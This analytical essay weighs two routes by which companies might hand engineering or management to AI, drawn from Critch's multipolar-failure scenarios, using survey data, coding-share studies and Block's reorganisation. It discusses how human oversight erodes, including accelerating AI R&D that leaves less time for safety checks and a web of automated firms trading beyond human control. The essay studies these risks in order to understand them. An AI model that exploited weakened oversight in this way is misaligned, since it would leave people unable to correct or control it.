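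Naam also argued that there was no sign yet of AI progress accelerating, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* That argument has held up poorly since METR looked at Anthropic's unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that someone who saw only the public models could argue for a steady pace with one sudden jump, but he thinks the internal models rule that out.

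Naam's point about diminishing returns holds up better. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whom Noahpinion also discusses, found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and concluded that new ideas are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel answers that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went very quickly from nearly useless to solving famous problems through persistence. He may be right about the research. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress within a year, but it had changed its mind several times about possible bottlenecks and wasn't confident.

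The comparison between the routes doesn't require a self-sustaining loop. In the invented table, a steady twofold speed-up is enough if it extends to management software and to companies' use of it.

The loop can also weaken oversight inside the laboratories. By June 2026 Anthropic had found that human code review was slowing its work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which limits the gain from speeding up only part of a process. If review takes a fifth of a project's time and AI makes everything else instant, the project goes at most five times faster. Any further speedup would require spending less time on review. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez adds that shorter cycles leave people less time to check that a new model is safe before it helps build the next one.

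### Research first or broad automation first?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, expects AI to transform AI research before it transforms most other work. In its scenario *AI 2027*, AI takes over programming, then AI research, and becomes far more capable than humans while most people still have jobs. The project's executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, said in late 2026 that the intelligence explosion would apparently "be happening in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). If he is right, managers on the engineering-first route would have little time between losing their understanding of the company's software and facing a system that could replace them.

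Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued the opposite in 2025, in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They think research contributes less to economic growth than people suppose. They also think a researcher's job takes many skills besides abstract reasoning, so by the time AI could do the whole job, it could do many other jobs too. They went on to co-found Mechanize, which aims to automate work of all kinds, so they have a commercial interest in this view.

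Erdil and Barnett think companies would hand over ordinary work, including some management, while people still did much of the research. This differs slightly from the management-first route, since warehouse or call-centre work might be automated before executives' work. But companies would spend years partly automated, and during that time the model's t and R would matter more than the speed of AI research.

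Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, gives a different reason to doubt that research alone would be enough. Reed argues that nobody can get good at solving problems without a source of them, and that the only source is slow, expensive work in the real world. This applies strongly to a manager-assistant. A laboratory can set its models endless programming exercises, but would struggle to invent a year of dealings between a manufacturer, its staff and its suppliers. Software that many companies already used to run their business would gain that experience as it worked, as the management assistant does in version 1a.

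So far, the evidence on timing favors AI Futures. AI seems to have doubled the pace of research at one leading laboratory before most companies had automated much of their work. Reed's argument still explains why the gain might stay concentrated in tasks like those on which METR measured it. A fast-improving coding assistant could write negotiation software within weeks, but learning whether the software negotiates well would still require testing it in real deals.

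### When each route is faster

Inside a single company, the management-first route takes oversight away faster if software can't check most business decisions, people's review time stays about the same, and the number of AI decisions grows. These conditions are fairly weak, and the growth needn't be fast. With t at 10% and decisions doubling only once every five and a half years, oversight of management would still fall to 80% after two years, level with engineering. Oversight of management would match oversight of engineering only if people greatly increased their review time, software could check about three-quarters of the decisions, or AI decisions barely increased.

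The engineering-first route is faster inside a company if people can no longer vouch for the automatic checks, so that t for engineering falls below about a third. It may also be faster if harm depends on the number of unchecked pieces of work rather than their share. With the model's original inputs, the amount of unchecked engineering work overtakes that of unchecked management work after about six months and is nearly five times as large by month 24. This matters most if a typical fault in the code can do as much damage as a typical bad decision, which is more plausible for software that signs contracts than for software that formats reports.

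Across a whole economy, the engineering-first route can also take oversight away faster if it makes the second tool arrive earlier. For that to happen, AI would have to make its own development at least twice as fast, the speedup would have to extend to judgements that are hard to verify, and companies would have to hand over decisions about twice as fast as they otherwise would. METR's assessment supports the first condition at one laboratory, for tasks that are easy to verify. It gives no direct evidence on the other two.

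## Does AI adoption so far look engineering-first?

AI adoption looks engineering-first at the companies that develop AI, where AI writes most of the code, as it does early in the engineering-first route. In the rest of the economy, firms most often report using AI for marketing, customer service and administration, and there is little sign of the later steps in version 1b.

### Three measures that can disagree

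Breadth is the share of firms that use AI for a given function. Depth is the share of that function's work that AI does. Autonomy depends on whether a person or another piece of software approves the result.

Suppose an economy has 100 firms. All of them advertise, and ten write software. Thirty-five firms use AI for marketing. It drafts 10% of their material, and some of them let it answer customers without anyone reading the replies. All ten software firms use AI, which writes 75% of their code, and engineers approve every change. Marketing is then ahead on breadth and autonomy, and engineering is ahead on depth.

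Version 1b requires coding assistants to spread through nearly every industry, do almost all of the engineers' work, and run projects themselves. Light use by many firms would meet only the first condition.

### Which business functions use AI most?

*Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), a release from Germany's Federal Statistical Office (Destatis), has the newest official figures by function. In 2026, 37% of German firms with at least ten employees used AI, up from 26% a year earlier. Engineering was not among the three most common purposes, which were marketing or sales (35% of firms using AI), administration or management (31%), and accounting, controlling or finance (28%). Firms could give several answers. These shares equal about 13%, 11% and 10% of all firms of that size.

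Across the EU in 2024, more firms also used AI for marketing than for administration. IO+'s *AI usage soars in European companies* (2025) cites data from Eurostat, the EU statistics office, showing that over 34% of firms using AI used it for marketing and sales, and over 27% for workflow and administration.

Customer service was the most common use in a different survey. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* covers a Eurobarometer poll of small, medium and mid-sized companies, in which 42% said they used AI or algorithmic management (software that assigns or monitors work). Of these users, 47% applied it to customer service and client relations. Most described their use as limited and experimental. Marketing and customer service overlap, so which ranks higher probably depends on how a survey words its categories.

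These surveys are poor at detecting automated engineering. A bakery with 12 employees needs marketing but writes no code, so engineering might rank below marketing even if every programmer in the country used AI. A fairer measure would count only firms that employ programmers, but none of these surveys reports one. The closest EU figure is the 9% of companies that used AI to generate text, speech or code in 2025, according to *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, a page on the EU's official data portal, data.europa.eu. The share that generated code can't be higher and is probably much lower, because writing text is a more common need.

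In 2025, more than 60% of EU companies in information and communication used some form of AI, compared with 20% of all companies. The figure was 40% in professional and scientific services and 34% in electricity and utilities, but generally below 12% in construction, transport and hospitality. Critch's production web needs construction and utilities, and later versions add freight. Of these, only utilities had an above-average rate of AI use.

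Estimates of total adoption also vary by source. Bitkom's *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026), a release from Germany's digital industry association, put the share of German companies using AI at 57%, 20 percentage points above the official figure for the same year. Differences in the sample and the wording probably explain most of that gap. In the United States, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) reported that the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on an unchanged question in the Census Bureau's business survey. Adoption also differs widely within the EU. Gruppo TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026), a summary of Eurostat's figures, gives 42% for Denmark and 16.4% for Italy.

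### How much of the code does AI write?

Google said in April 2026 that AI wrote 75% of its new code. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Both companies measured their own code and sell AI models that write code, so they have an interest in high numbers. They also have some choice about what to count. If an engineer rewrites half of an AI's draft, a company could reasonably count the result as AI-written or not.

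An independent estimate is much lower. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) estimate that AI wrote 29% of the functions (the small building blocks of a program) that developers in the United States wrote in the programming language Python. The United States had a modest and shrinking lead over other countries. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise AI-generated Python functions and ran it on more than 30 million sets of changes that 170,000 developers had saved to GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code.

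The estimate dates from 2025, before much of the recent growth at Google and Anthropic. It also includes developers who don't use AI, and code on a public website may differ from what companies write internally. So the figure for a typical software company in late 2026 is probably above 29% but far below 80%.

The share of code that AI writes can rise without much change in total output. If AI wrote 29 of every 100 functions and people still wrote as many as before, the total would have grown from 71 to 100, or by 41%. But the estimated increase in quarterly output in Daniotti and colleagues' 2026 data release, measured in online code contributions, is only 3.6%. The comparison is rough because contributions and functions are different units, but it suggests that AI mostly wrote functions that people would otherwise have written. That is consistent with the start of version 1b, in which engineers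 hand over their existing work.

Marketing and administration have no comparable figure. A firm that uses AI to draft one advertisement a year counts the same in the surveys as one that uses it for every advertisement. AI adoption therefore looks deepest in engineering partly because engineering leaves a record that researchers can examine line by line.

### Who approves the result?

People still approve most business decisions. In the Eurobarometer survey that The Brussels Times reported, companies described only 2% of decisions as fully automated, while 61% said AI helped them decide.

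Some software teams have gone further. At the company He et al. studied, which was enthusiastic about AI, about a third of pull requests had no human reviewer by April 2026, though a pull request matters less than most business decisions. Whether humans approve the work is also only one sign of autonomy, and even at Anthropic, AI wasn't yet completing research work entirely alone.

In companies that write a lot of software, engineering is ahead in depth of AI use and probably in autonomy. Marketing, customer service and administration lead in breadth among the uses the surveys single out.

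### More code, but not many more products

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied what happens to AI-assisted code after developers write it. They combined data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers with records of their AI use, and compared those who took up a tool with similar developers. They distinguished between autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines, interactive agents, which work through a task with a programmer, and autonomous agents, which work on their own.

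Autocomplete raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 40%. The cumulative gain reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous ones. The move to autonomous agents, which resembles version 1b most closely, therefore raised commits from 2.4 to 2.8 times the original number. This 17% increase was much smaller than the increase from the move to interactive agents.

The gains were much smaller for finished products. Developers made 2.8 times as many commits, but releases, the versions they publish for people to use, rose by only about 30%, so each release now took more than twice as many commits. Some of this may be harmless, because agents may save their work in smaller steps and each release may contain more. But Demirer and colleagues also found that four major app marketplaces had a moderate increase in the number of new apps and no increase in total usage.

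They attribute the pattern to weak links, the slow human steps in a chain of production. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that a 10% fall in the cost of AI relative to human effort raises the amount of AI used per unit of human effort by only about 2.5%. AI and people therefore work mostly as complements, each limiting what the other can achieve.

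### Testing version 1b step by step

Version 1b of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* makes six claims that can be compared with what companies had done by late 2026.

| Step in version 1b | Status in late 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tools spread through nearly every industry | Partly true | data.europa.eu on differences between industries; Daniotti and colleagues on code |
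| Software largely replaces engineers | Not observed | Demirer and colleagues on the continuing need for human effort |
| Firms without the tools fall behind | Many firms fear it, but the evidence is weak | Bitkom on fears; Destatis on firms that haven't considered AI |
| Software negotiates with other firms | Begun, with people on the other side | A trial at Walmart |
| Software decides what to build next | Rare | The Brussels Times on automated decisions |
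| Trade closes to outsiders | No sign of it | Inferred from what firms use AI for |

The first step is further along than the industry figures suggest, because a construction company can depend on AI-written code without using a coding assistant itself. It can buy accounting or scheduling software from a vendor whose engineers use one. But in Critch's story, the tools replace engineers inside companies in nearly every industry, and most small firms don't employ engineers.

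On the second step, an elasticity of 0.25 is strong evidence that software companies couldn't yet do without engineers. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of people reviewing code grew by half even as AI took over much of the writing. Neither study measures employment across the economy, so companies could still be hiring fewer beginners than they otherwise would. Daniotti and colleagues also found signs that programmers who use AI move more readily into unfamiliar areas of software. These programmers are doing a wider job rather than leaving it, as engineers do in version 1b.

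The third step matters most to Critch's argument because competition drives the whole process. Bitkom found that a third of German companies saw AI as a threat to their existence, though it isn't clear how many feared faster rivals and how many feared that AI would replace their product. Bitkom also found that most companies using AI said it had made them more competitive, and that nine in ten companies thought they were only at the beginning with AI.

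Destatis' figures are harder to reconcile with strong pressure to adopt AI. Of the German firms that didn't use AI in 2026, only 18% had considered it. That leaves about 52% of all firms neither using AI nor having considered it, which would be strange if they were visibly losing business to rivals that used it. Among the non-users that had considered AI, 65% gave lack of knowledge as a reason for not going ahead, 61% mentioned data protection, and 36% mentioned high costs.

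Companies that adopt AI may do better, but the evidence doesn't establish that AI is the reason. In *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, a working paper for the European association of chambers of commerce, Colajanni (2026) found that higher AI adoption was associated with higher output per worker between 2021 and 2025. The analysis controlled for permanent differences between the groups it compared, but it couldn't rule out that firms that were already improving adopted AI sooner. The gain was most visible in marketing and sales, so any competitive pressure may be strongest outside engineering.

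McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on AI, surveyed firms for *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026). Among those with revenue above a billion dollars, 40% were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. These figures are rough, because managers answered for their own companies and "scaling up" can mean many things. Still, they suggest that large firms are expanding their use of AI faster than they are earning money from it.

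None of these sources isolates coding tools, the subject of the third step. The closest evidence is that total usage in the app marketplaces stayed flat. That could have happened even if developers who used AI took users from those who didn't, so the finding doesn't show whether some firms fell behind.

### Software that negotiates

Negotiation software already exists, but it developed separately from coding assistants, whereas in version 1b it grows out of them. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, a 2022 article in Harvard Business Review, describes a trial in which a chatbot negotiated with 89 of Walmart's suppliers and reached agreement with 64% of them. Walmart bought the software from a specialist start-up, Pactum, before coding agents were in wide use.

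Walmart's trial is some evidence against the order in version 1b, because a retailer can automate a negotiation by buying a tool from one vendor, without first automating its own engineering. Coding assistants could still make such tools more common, because a company too small to interest a vendor could ask an assistant to build one.

The Walmart software also dealt with people. The speed advantage in Critch's story comes from having software on both sides, so that neither company waits for a salesperson. Suppose a deal takes five rounds, each side answers once per round, software answers in a minute, and a person takes a working day. The deal takes ten working days with people on both sides, about five with software on one side, and ten minutes with software on both. If real deals work this way, closed trade between automated companies could stay negligible for years and then grow quickly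 once enough suppliers had the software.

None of the surveys above counts deals with software on both sides, so they can't show whether such growth has started. The uses they do measure, such as customer service and marketing, suggest a different kind of economy. Most customers are still people or companies that people run, and a group of firms that was closing itself off would have little use for customer service or marketing.

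The remaining step is software that decides what to build next. This would be visible first at the AI laboratories, but even there, people set the priorities. At ordinary companies, the 2% of decisions that are fully automated probably include many routine ones, such as approving a refund, so the share of automated decisions about new products must be even smaller.

### Does the bottleneck lead to automated management?

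A simplified version of Demirer and colleagues' result shows how strongly a company might want to automate the human steps. Let C be coding activity and H the human effort that goes into everything else a release requires, with both set to 1 before AI. A standard formula for combining two inputs gives the number of releases as

Y = (aC^(−3) + (1 − a)H^(−3))^(−1/3).

The elasticity of 0.25 gives an exponent of (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. The weight a is set to 0.57 so that 2.8 times as much coding gives 1.3 times as many releases, as in the data. The rest is illustrative.

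| Coding activity | Human effort on the other steps | Releases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.8 | 1 | 1.30 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.33 |
| 2.8 | 2 | 2.32 |

Under these assumptions, even infinitely fast coding would add only another three percentage points to releases, while doubling the effort on the other steps would raise releases by 79%. A company could double that effort by hiring more people or by finding software that did half the work on those steps as well as people do. If the software were cheaper, competition would push companies towards it, as Critch predicts.

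But those other steps include code review, testing, security checks and deployment, which come between a commit and a release and are mostly engineering. The company that He and colleagues studied dealt with its bottleneck by having AI review the code. That automates more of a firm's engineering while its managers keep their jobs, and it removes human oversight of the code sooner.

Choosing what to build is closer to management, and AI coding tools may have pulled people away from it. Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, found that developers with access to GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, shifted their time from project management to coding. They may have needed less coordination because each of them could do more alone, in which case some management work disappears without any software taking it over. Or coding may have become more pleasant,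 and they neglected the work that was holding up their projects, in which case the bottleneck gets worse and a manager-assistant becomes more valuable.

A company might also automate management without automating engineering first. German firms already use AI for administration or management almost as often as for marketing. Some of these firms have no programmers, so a coding bottleneck can't have led them to use AI this way.

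The flat usage figures are the best reason to think the route could also stall. People have limited time to use software, and automating management doesn't give them more. Releasing apps faster doesn't help a company much if nobody has time for another one. This limit applies much less to software that businesses buy or make for themselves, which the app marketplaces don't cover. For example, a factory can save money with a better scheduling program even if its customers never notice.

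The elasticity of 0.25 applies to the tools that developers used up to early 2026. If later agents can reliably test, review and release software, fewer steps in the chain would need people, and a new estimate would be higher. If the stall continues, commits would keep rising while releases stayed close to 1.3 times their old level.

People's limited time would also stop mattering if the customers were machines. Automated companies could buy any number of new programs for other software to use, since no person would have to open them. That would give developers a reason to turn from human customers to automated ones, and this shift would be an early sign of the trade that the rest of version 1b depends on.

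## Does AI adoption so far look management-first?

AI adoption looks management-first mainly in driving, delivery and warehouse work, where people have taken instructions from software for years while doing the physical work. At higher levels, people still run the companies. In 2026 the payments company Block set out to give its middle managers' work to software, but it cut staff while that software was at an early stage.

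### Software as dispatcher and supervisor

A ride-hailing app chooses which driver to offer a trip, sets the fare, tracks the car and collects the passenger's rating. Delivery apps do much the same with couriers. In many warehouses, a handheld scanner tells a worker which item to fetch next and records how long it takes. Dispatchers and shift supervisors used to do this kind of work, which is management in the ordinary sense because it involves deciding who does what and how quickly, and judging whether they did it well.

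People still make the larger decisions. Executives choose which cities to enter, how much of each fare the company keeps and how fast a warehouse should run, and engineers can change the rules for matching drivers with passengers. Oversight therefore varies widely within one company. An executive can watch waiting times across a city and order a change, while a driver who stops getting good offers may have no way to find out why and no supervisor to ask.

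Ride-hailing companies mostly skipped the advisory stage that opens version 1a, because their founders built them around the software and had few human dispatchers to replace. Software could also direct drivers long before it could give good advice about strategy, because matching a passenger with a nearby car is easier and the company finds out within minutes whether the match worked.

### How common is software that manages people?

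The broadest evidence comes from the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), which surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Japan and the United States. It asked whether their firms used any of 15 kinds of tool. Some instruct workers, for example by allocating shifts, tasks or clients. Others monitor workers' speed, their location or the tone of their calls and emails. The rest evaluate workers, by setting targets or by rewarding and punishing performance.

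| Share of firms using the tools | United States | Four European countries | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of the 15 | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| Tools that instruct workers | about 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Tools that monitor workers | about 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Tools that evaluate workers | about 90% | 35% | 11% |

More than three-quarters of the American managers said their firms had ten or more of the tools. These figures are very high, but they measure breadth of adoption, and the definition is loose. According to the OECD, many of the tools don't use AI, and software that only collects data about workers also counts. A café whose staff clock in on a tablet would count as an adopter, as would a warehouse where software controls every minute of the shift.

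The tools with the most serious consequences are less common. Across all six countries, 14% of firms had software that punished poor performance and 23% had software that rewarded good performance.

Unlike the managers in version 1a, those in the survey hadn't handed over most of their work. About 60% said they needed more analytical skills because of the tools, and 32% said they needed more social skills, such as resolving conflicts. So far, the software seems to have changed managers' jobs more than it has eliminated them. But the OECD could only survey people who were still managers, so the results leave out anyone software had already replaced.

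Sixty per cent of these managers said the tools had improved their own decisions, because they had more information, decided faster and had more freedom to decide. Nearly two-thirds had at least one concern about the tools. The most common were unclear accountability for wrong decisions (28%), inability to follow the software's logic (27%) and poor protection of workers' physical and mental health (27%).

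The complaint about logic bears most directly on oversight, because a company would normally rely on these managers to catch the software's mistakes. More than a quarter of them reported that they couldn't follow its logic. Nearly 90% said their firms had some safeguard, most often written guidelines, which can tell a manager when to question the software but don't help her understand its answer.

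### What newer surveys add

The OECD published its results in February 2025, before most companies had tried AI agents. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez et al., 2025) uses a survey of workers in all 27 EU countries from 2024 and 2025. On average, a third used AI for their jobs, and chatbot use was rising quickly. A worker who asks a chatbot for help is directing the software, so this growth is weak evidence for version 1a.

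Workers may also not know when software is managing them. In UNI Europa's union survey, *Algorithmic management*, 34% of respondents didn't know whether their employer used such tools. Most respondents worked in IT and telecommunications, so they probably understood software better than most people, and the sample doesn't represent European workers as a whole.

Employers can miss bias in their hiring tools too. Shaping Tomorrow's trend report *The Manager in the Machine* (2026) describes a Stanford study of four million job applications that one vendor's algorithm had screened for 156 employers. The researchers found clear racial disparities. The vendor's own audits had found no bias, because they combined results that the researchers examined separately. All 156 employers could have missed the disparities by trusting the same audits.

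### Fewer managers or automated managers?

When a company removes a layer of managers, software might take over their work, the remaining managers might take on larger teams, or staff might coordinate among themselves. Some of the work might also turn out to be unnecessary. Only the handover to software fits version 1a, and a count of managers isn't enough to distinguish it from the others.

Companies also began cutting managers before software could plausibly do managers' work. Munis (2026) reports that they had been flattening their organisations and removing middle managers for years before Block's reorganisation. Some of the cuts in 2025 and 2026 would probably have happened without AI.

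Fortune reported in May 2026 that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had laid off 14% of its staff and replaced managers with "player-coaches". A player-coach does the same work as the rest of the team and also helps them improve. If AI lets her finish her own work faster, she has more time for them, but a person still manages the team. This change is weaker than the one version 1a describes, even when a company presents it as the result of AI.

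### What Block says it is building

Block, which owns the payment service Square and the money app Cash App, announced in February 2026 that it was cutting more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 jobs. Weeks later, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, and board member Roelof Botha explained the plan in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*. They argue that companies have layers of managers mainly to pass information up and down. Block's staff work remotely, so their decisions, discussions, designs and code all leave records. Software could turn these records into a constantly updated picture of the company, and employees would no longer need a manager to tell them what was going on.

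This is close to the management assistant in version 1a. Dorsey and Botha intend to keep three kinds of role. Specialists build and run things. Others take charge of a particular problem, perhaps for 90 days, with authority to draw on other teams. Player-coaches replace traditional managers.

They leave important decisions to people, especially ethical questions, new situations and mistakes that could ruin the company. In *Jack Dorsey*, a podcast from Sequoia, the investment firm where Botha is a partner, the host suggested that AI would make most of the decisions in such a company, and both men disagreed. Botha thought managers would set the goals and staff would correct the software, and Dorsey said that it would give people better information for deciding. So by its leaders' account, Block is automating the flow of information to the people who decide. This covers much of what middle managers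 do but stops short of version 1a.

Dorsey also said that at most about five people stood between him and any other employee, and that he wanted to cut that to two or three within the year. The table shows what that cut would mean for a company of 6,000 people if every team were the same size.

| People between Dorsey and the most distant employee | Average team | Managers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Five | about 4 people | about 1,470 |
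| Three | about 8 or 9 | about 700 |
| Two | about 18 | about 340 |

Real teams vary in size, so these figures are rough. But Dorsey and Botha write that one leader can manage between three and eight people. A player-coach who spent an hour a week with each member of an 18-person team would use almost half her working week before doing any of her own work. The plan therefore depends on the software doing much of the old managers' job.

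Fewer layers of management could improve Dorsey's own oversight, because each person who passes a report upward can soften bad news. But the software learns only from what people record. Dorsey and Botha acknowledge that people sense things the software can't, such as trust and the feeling in a room, and with fewer middle managers, less of that would reach Dorsey.

### Engineering came first at Block

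Block's published results are mostly about engineering. Block's *Form 8-K* (2026), a May filing with a letter to shareholders, says production code changes per engineer had risen to more than 2.5 times their January level. A tool called Builderbot was making 15% of these changes almost alone, with people stepping in only to approve the release. In the first two weeks of April, AI tools reviewed over 90% of proposed changes.

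The increase per engineer is partly a result of the layoffs. If Block cut its engineers by the same 40% as the rest of its staff, the total number of changes rose only about 1.5 times, which would still be a real increase with far fewer people. Block also said that problems after code changes had fallen by more than 70% in a year. That is a good sign, but the company measured this itself and gave no outside figures.

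The letter does not measure whether software was coordinating staff as well as managers had. Dorsey and Botha called the change an early stage and expected parts of it to break. By November, Dorsey was more confident and told shareholders that Block had "meaningfully crossed the chasm" in its transformation, according to International Business Times' *Block Shares Jump on ASX After Third-Quarter Beat*. But that was his judgement, and it concerned the whole company rather than its management.

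### Did AI cause the layoffs?

A company can give AI as its reason for layoffs even if AI did not make them possible. *Twitter cofounder Jack Dorsey breaks down his thought process* (Burleigh, 2026) reports that Block's leaders tried new AI models over the winter holidays, then set the size of their layoffs by asking how few people they would need to keep the service running, satisfy regulators, keep their promises to investors and rebuild the company around AI. The decision took about three weeks. They kept some extra staff in case they had made mistakes, and Dorsey admitted that they had.

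Only part of that exercise depends on AI, since any overstaffed company could ask how few employees it needed and get a low number. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey's Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) reported that Block had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged. A critic quoted in The American Bazaar pointed out that Block had grown from 3,900 employees in December 2019 to 12,500 three years later. After the cuts, it would still have about 50% more employees than in 2019.

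Bloomberg's *Dorsey's 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026) described a wider worry that companies were using AI to make ordinary cost-cutting look like progress. Block's finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, rejected that explanation, telling Fortune (2026) that the layoffs were about giving teams better tools, not about "bloat". Block expected its gross profit per employee to reach about $2 million in 2026, double the figure for 2025.

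Most of that doubling follows from the layoffs. CNA's *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* gives an expected gross profit of $12.63 billion for 2026, up 22%, which implies about $10.35 billion for 2025. Divided among 10,000 employees, the 2025 figure is just over $1 million each. Divided among 6,000, it would be about $1.7 million each, even with no growth. Gross profit per employee would therefore have risen sharply whether AI had replaced the workers or Block had simply had too many of them.

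Block dismissed managers without first showing that software was doing their work, and it described the replacement as unfinished. This counts against the claim that AI had already taken over their jobs. AI may still have given Dorsey the confidence to cut deeper than he otherwise would have, and faster coding makes it plausible that AI reduced the need for some engineers. The evidence that it reduced the need for managers is much weaker. The Block and Coinbase percentages cover all staff, so they don't show how many of the lost jobs were in management.

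In November the Observer's *Block CEO Jack Dorsey Takes A.I. Tools to Market* (2026) mentioned a reported second round of layoffs at Block that year. A second round could mean that software had taken over more work, or that the company needed to save more money. If Block's software really does the coordinating, the company should be able to go several years without rebuilding its layers of managers. Dorsey and Botha note that Spotify experimented with small independent teams but went back towards conventional management as it grew.

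### AI in the boardroom

Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund has reportedly put an AI system on its board. The seat gives the AI some formal authority, but its actual control depends on how the other members treat it.

Suppose a board has eight human members and one AI with a full vote. If each person voted at random, the AI's vote would break a tie about 27% of the time. Board members usually agree far more often than random voters would. If each person had a 90% chance of supporting a proposal, the AI would decide fewer than one vote in 200. It would have much more influence if people followed it. If three members always voted with the AI and the other five voted at random, its side would win about 97% of the time, compared with 64% if all eight voted at random.

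To judge whether an AI board member has real authority, we would need to know how often its colleagues change their minds after hearing from it and whether they ever vote against its advice. Its voting rights matter less. An AI that only prepared the board's papers could have more real authority than one with a vote, because it would choose what the directors read.

Dorsey has suggested something like this for Block. In the Sequoia interview, he imagined directors questioning the company's software whenever they liked instead of relying on quarterly slides. That could make them better informed, and more frequent questions would make it harder for executives to hide a problem. But directors would still need to check some answers with employees, because the same system would be helping to run the company.

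So far, people have made Block's biggest decisions. Dorsey and his colleagues decided on the layoffs, and he then explained his reasons in a note to the board, which accepted them.

### Testing version 1a step by step

The table compares version 1a of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* with what companies had done by late 2026.

| Step in version 1a | Status in late 2026 | Evidence |
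|---|---|---|
| Software recommends business decisions | Happening | Block on its Managerbot tool |
| Software directs staff | Common for single tasks, rare for a whole manager's job | OECD |
| Software replaces managers at various levels | A few companies say they have begun; the effect is unproven | Dorsey and Botha; Fortune on Coinbase |
| Software replaces chief executives | Not observed | Sequoia's interview with Dorsey and Botha |
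| Firms that don't automate decisions fall behind | No clear sign | CNA and International Business Times on Block's growth |
| An engineering tool appears only after the web has formed | Already false | Block on Builderbot |

Managerbot is the clearest example of the opening step. Block offers it to businesses that use Square, and more than a million had access by May 2026. It can warn a restaurant owner that food costs are creeping up or that wages are rising faster than sales. Block says about 70% of conversations with Managerbot and its consumer version began with a prompt from the software. It also found that customers came back more often when the software helped them do something than when it only informed them. This gives Block a commercial reason to move from advice towards action, as in version 1a.

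Version 1a is true only if companies that don't follow suffer, and Block is a poor test of that. Its gross profit rose 22% in the third quarter of 2026, but CNA credited the strength of Cash App and steady consumer spending. Cash App also lends money, and Block's losses on loans and other payments rose 66%, or about $238 million. That increase equaled roughly two-fifths of the increase in gross profit. More lending to more customers could explain much of the growth without any advantage from automated management.

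Firms that had held back told the OECD that high cost was their main reason in every country. Staff resistance came second, except in the United States, where managers cited a lack of skills. These answers don't suggest much urgency, though a firm losing customers to automated rivals might still give them.

Block might increase competitive pressure by selling its methods. In November it introduced Builderlab, a platform that other companies can use to organise work among people and AI agents. Builderlab is built on Buzz, a free workspace that Block released in July. Some developers who tried Buzz complained of bugs. Block expected its first income from these AI tools in the fourth quarter, so nobody yet knows whether customers will pay for them or whether the tools will replace any managers.

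### Different industries, different orders

The last row of the table is the biggest problem for version 1a as a description of the whole economy. Block says in its letter that the systems behind its faster engineering are also the foundation for Managerbot, which is closer to version 1b.

But a restaurant that uses Managerbot has no engineers to replace. Its owner may let the software advise her on staffing and prices while people still cook and serve the food, so to her automation looks management-first. An engineering-first company's product can therefore begin a management-first change at its customer. Neither version describes this, because in each one companies in nearly every industry automate in the same order.

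The owner and Block, which sells her the software, also lose different kinds of oversight. She can see whether her profits improve, but she can't inspect the code or ask the engineers why it recommended fewer waiters on Tuesdays. Block's engineers can examine the code but can't visit a million businesses. If the software made the same bad recommendation to thousands of restaurants, each owner might think she had just been unlucky.

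Companies can also stop partway through version 1a. Some ride-hailing companies have let software direct their drivers for more than a decade without handing over their business decisions, and Block could use software only to pass information along for just as long.

Neither story fits physical work well. Both introduce robots late, after the web exists, but in ride-hailing, driving may be the next big job to automate. A company could then replace most of the people its software manages while keeping its human executives and engineers.
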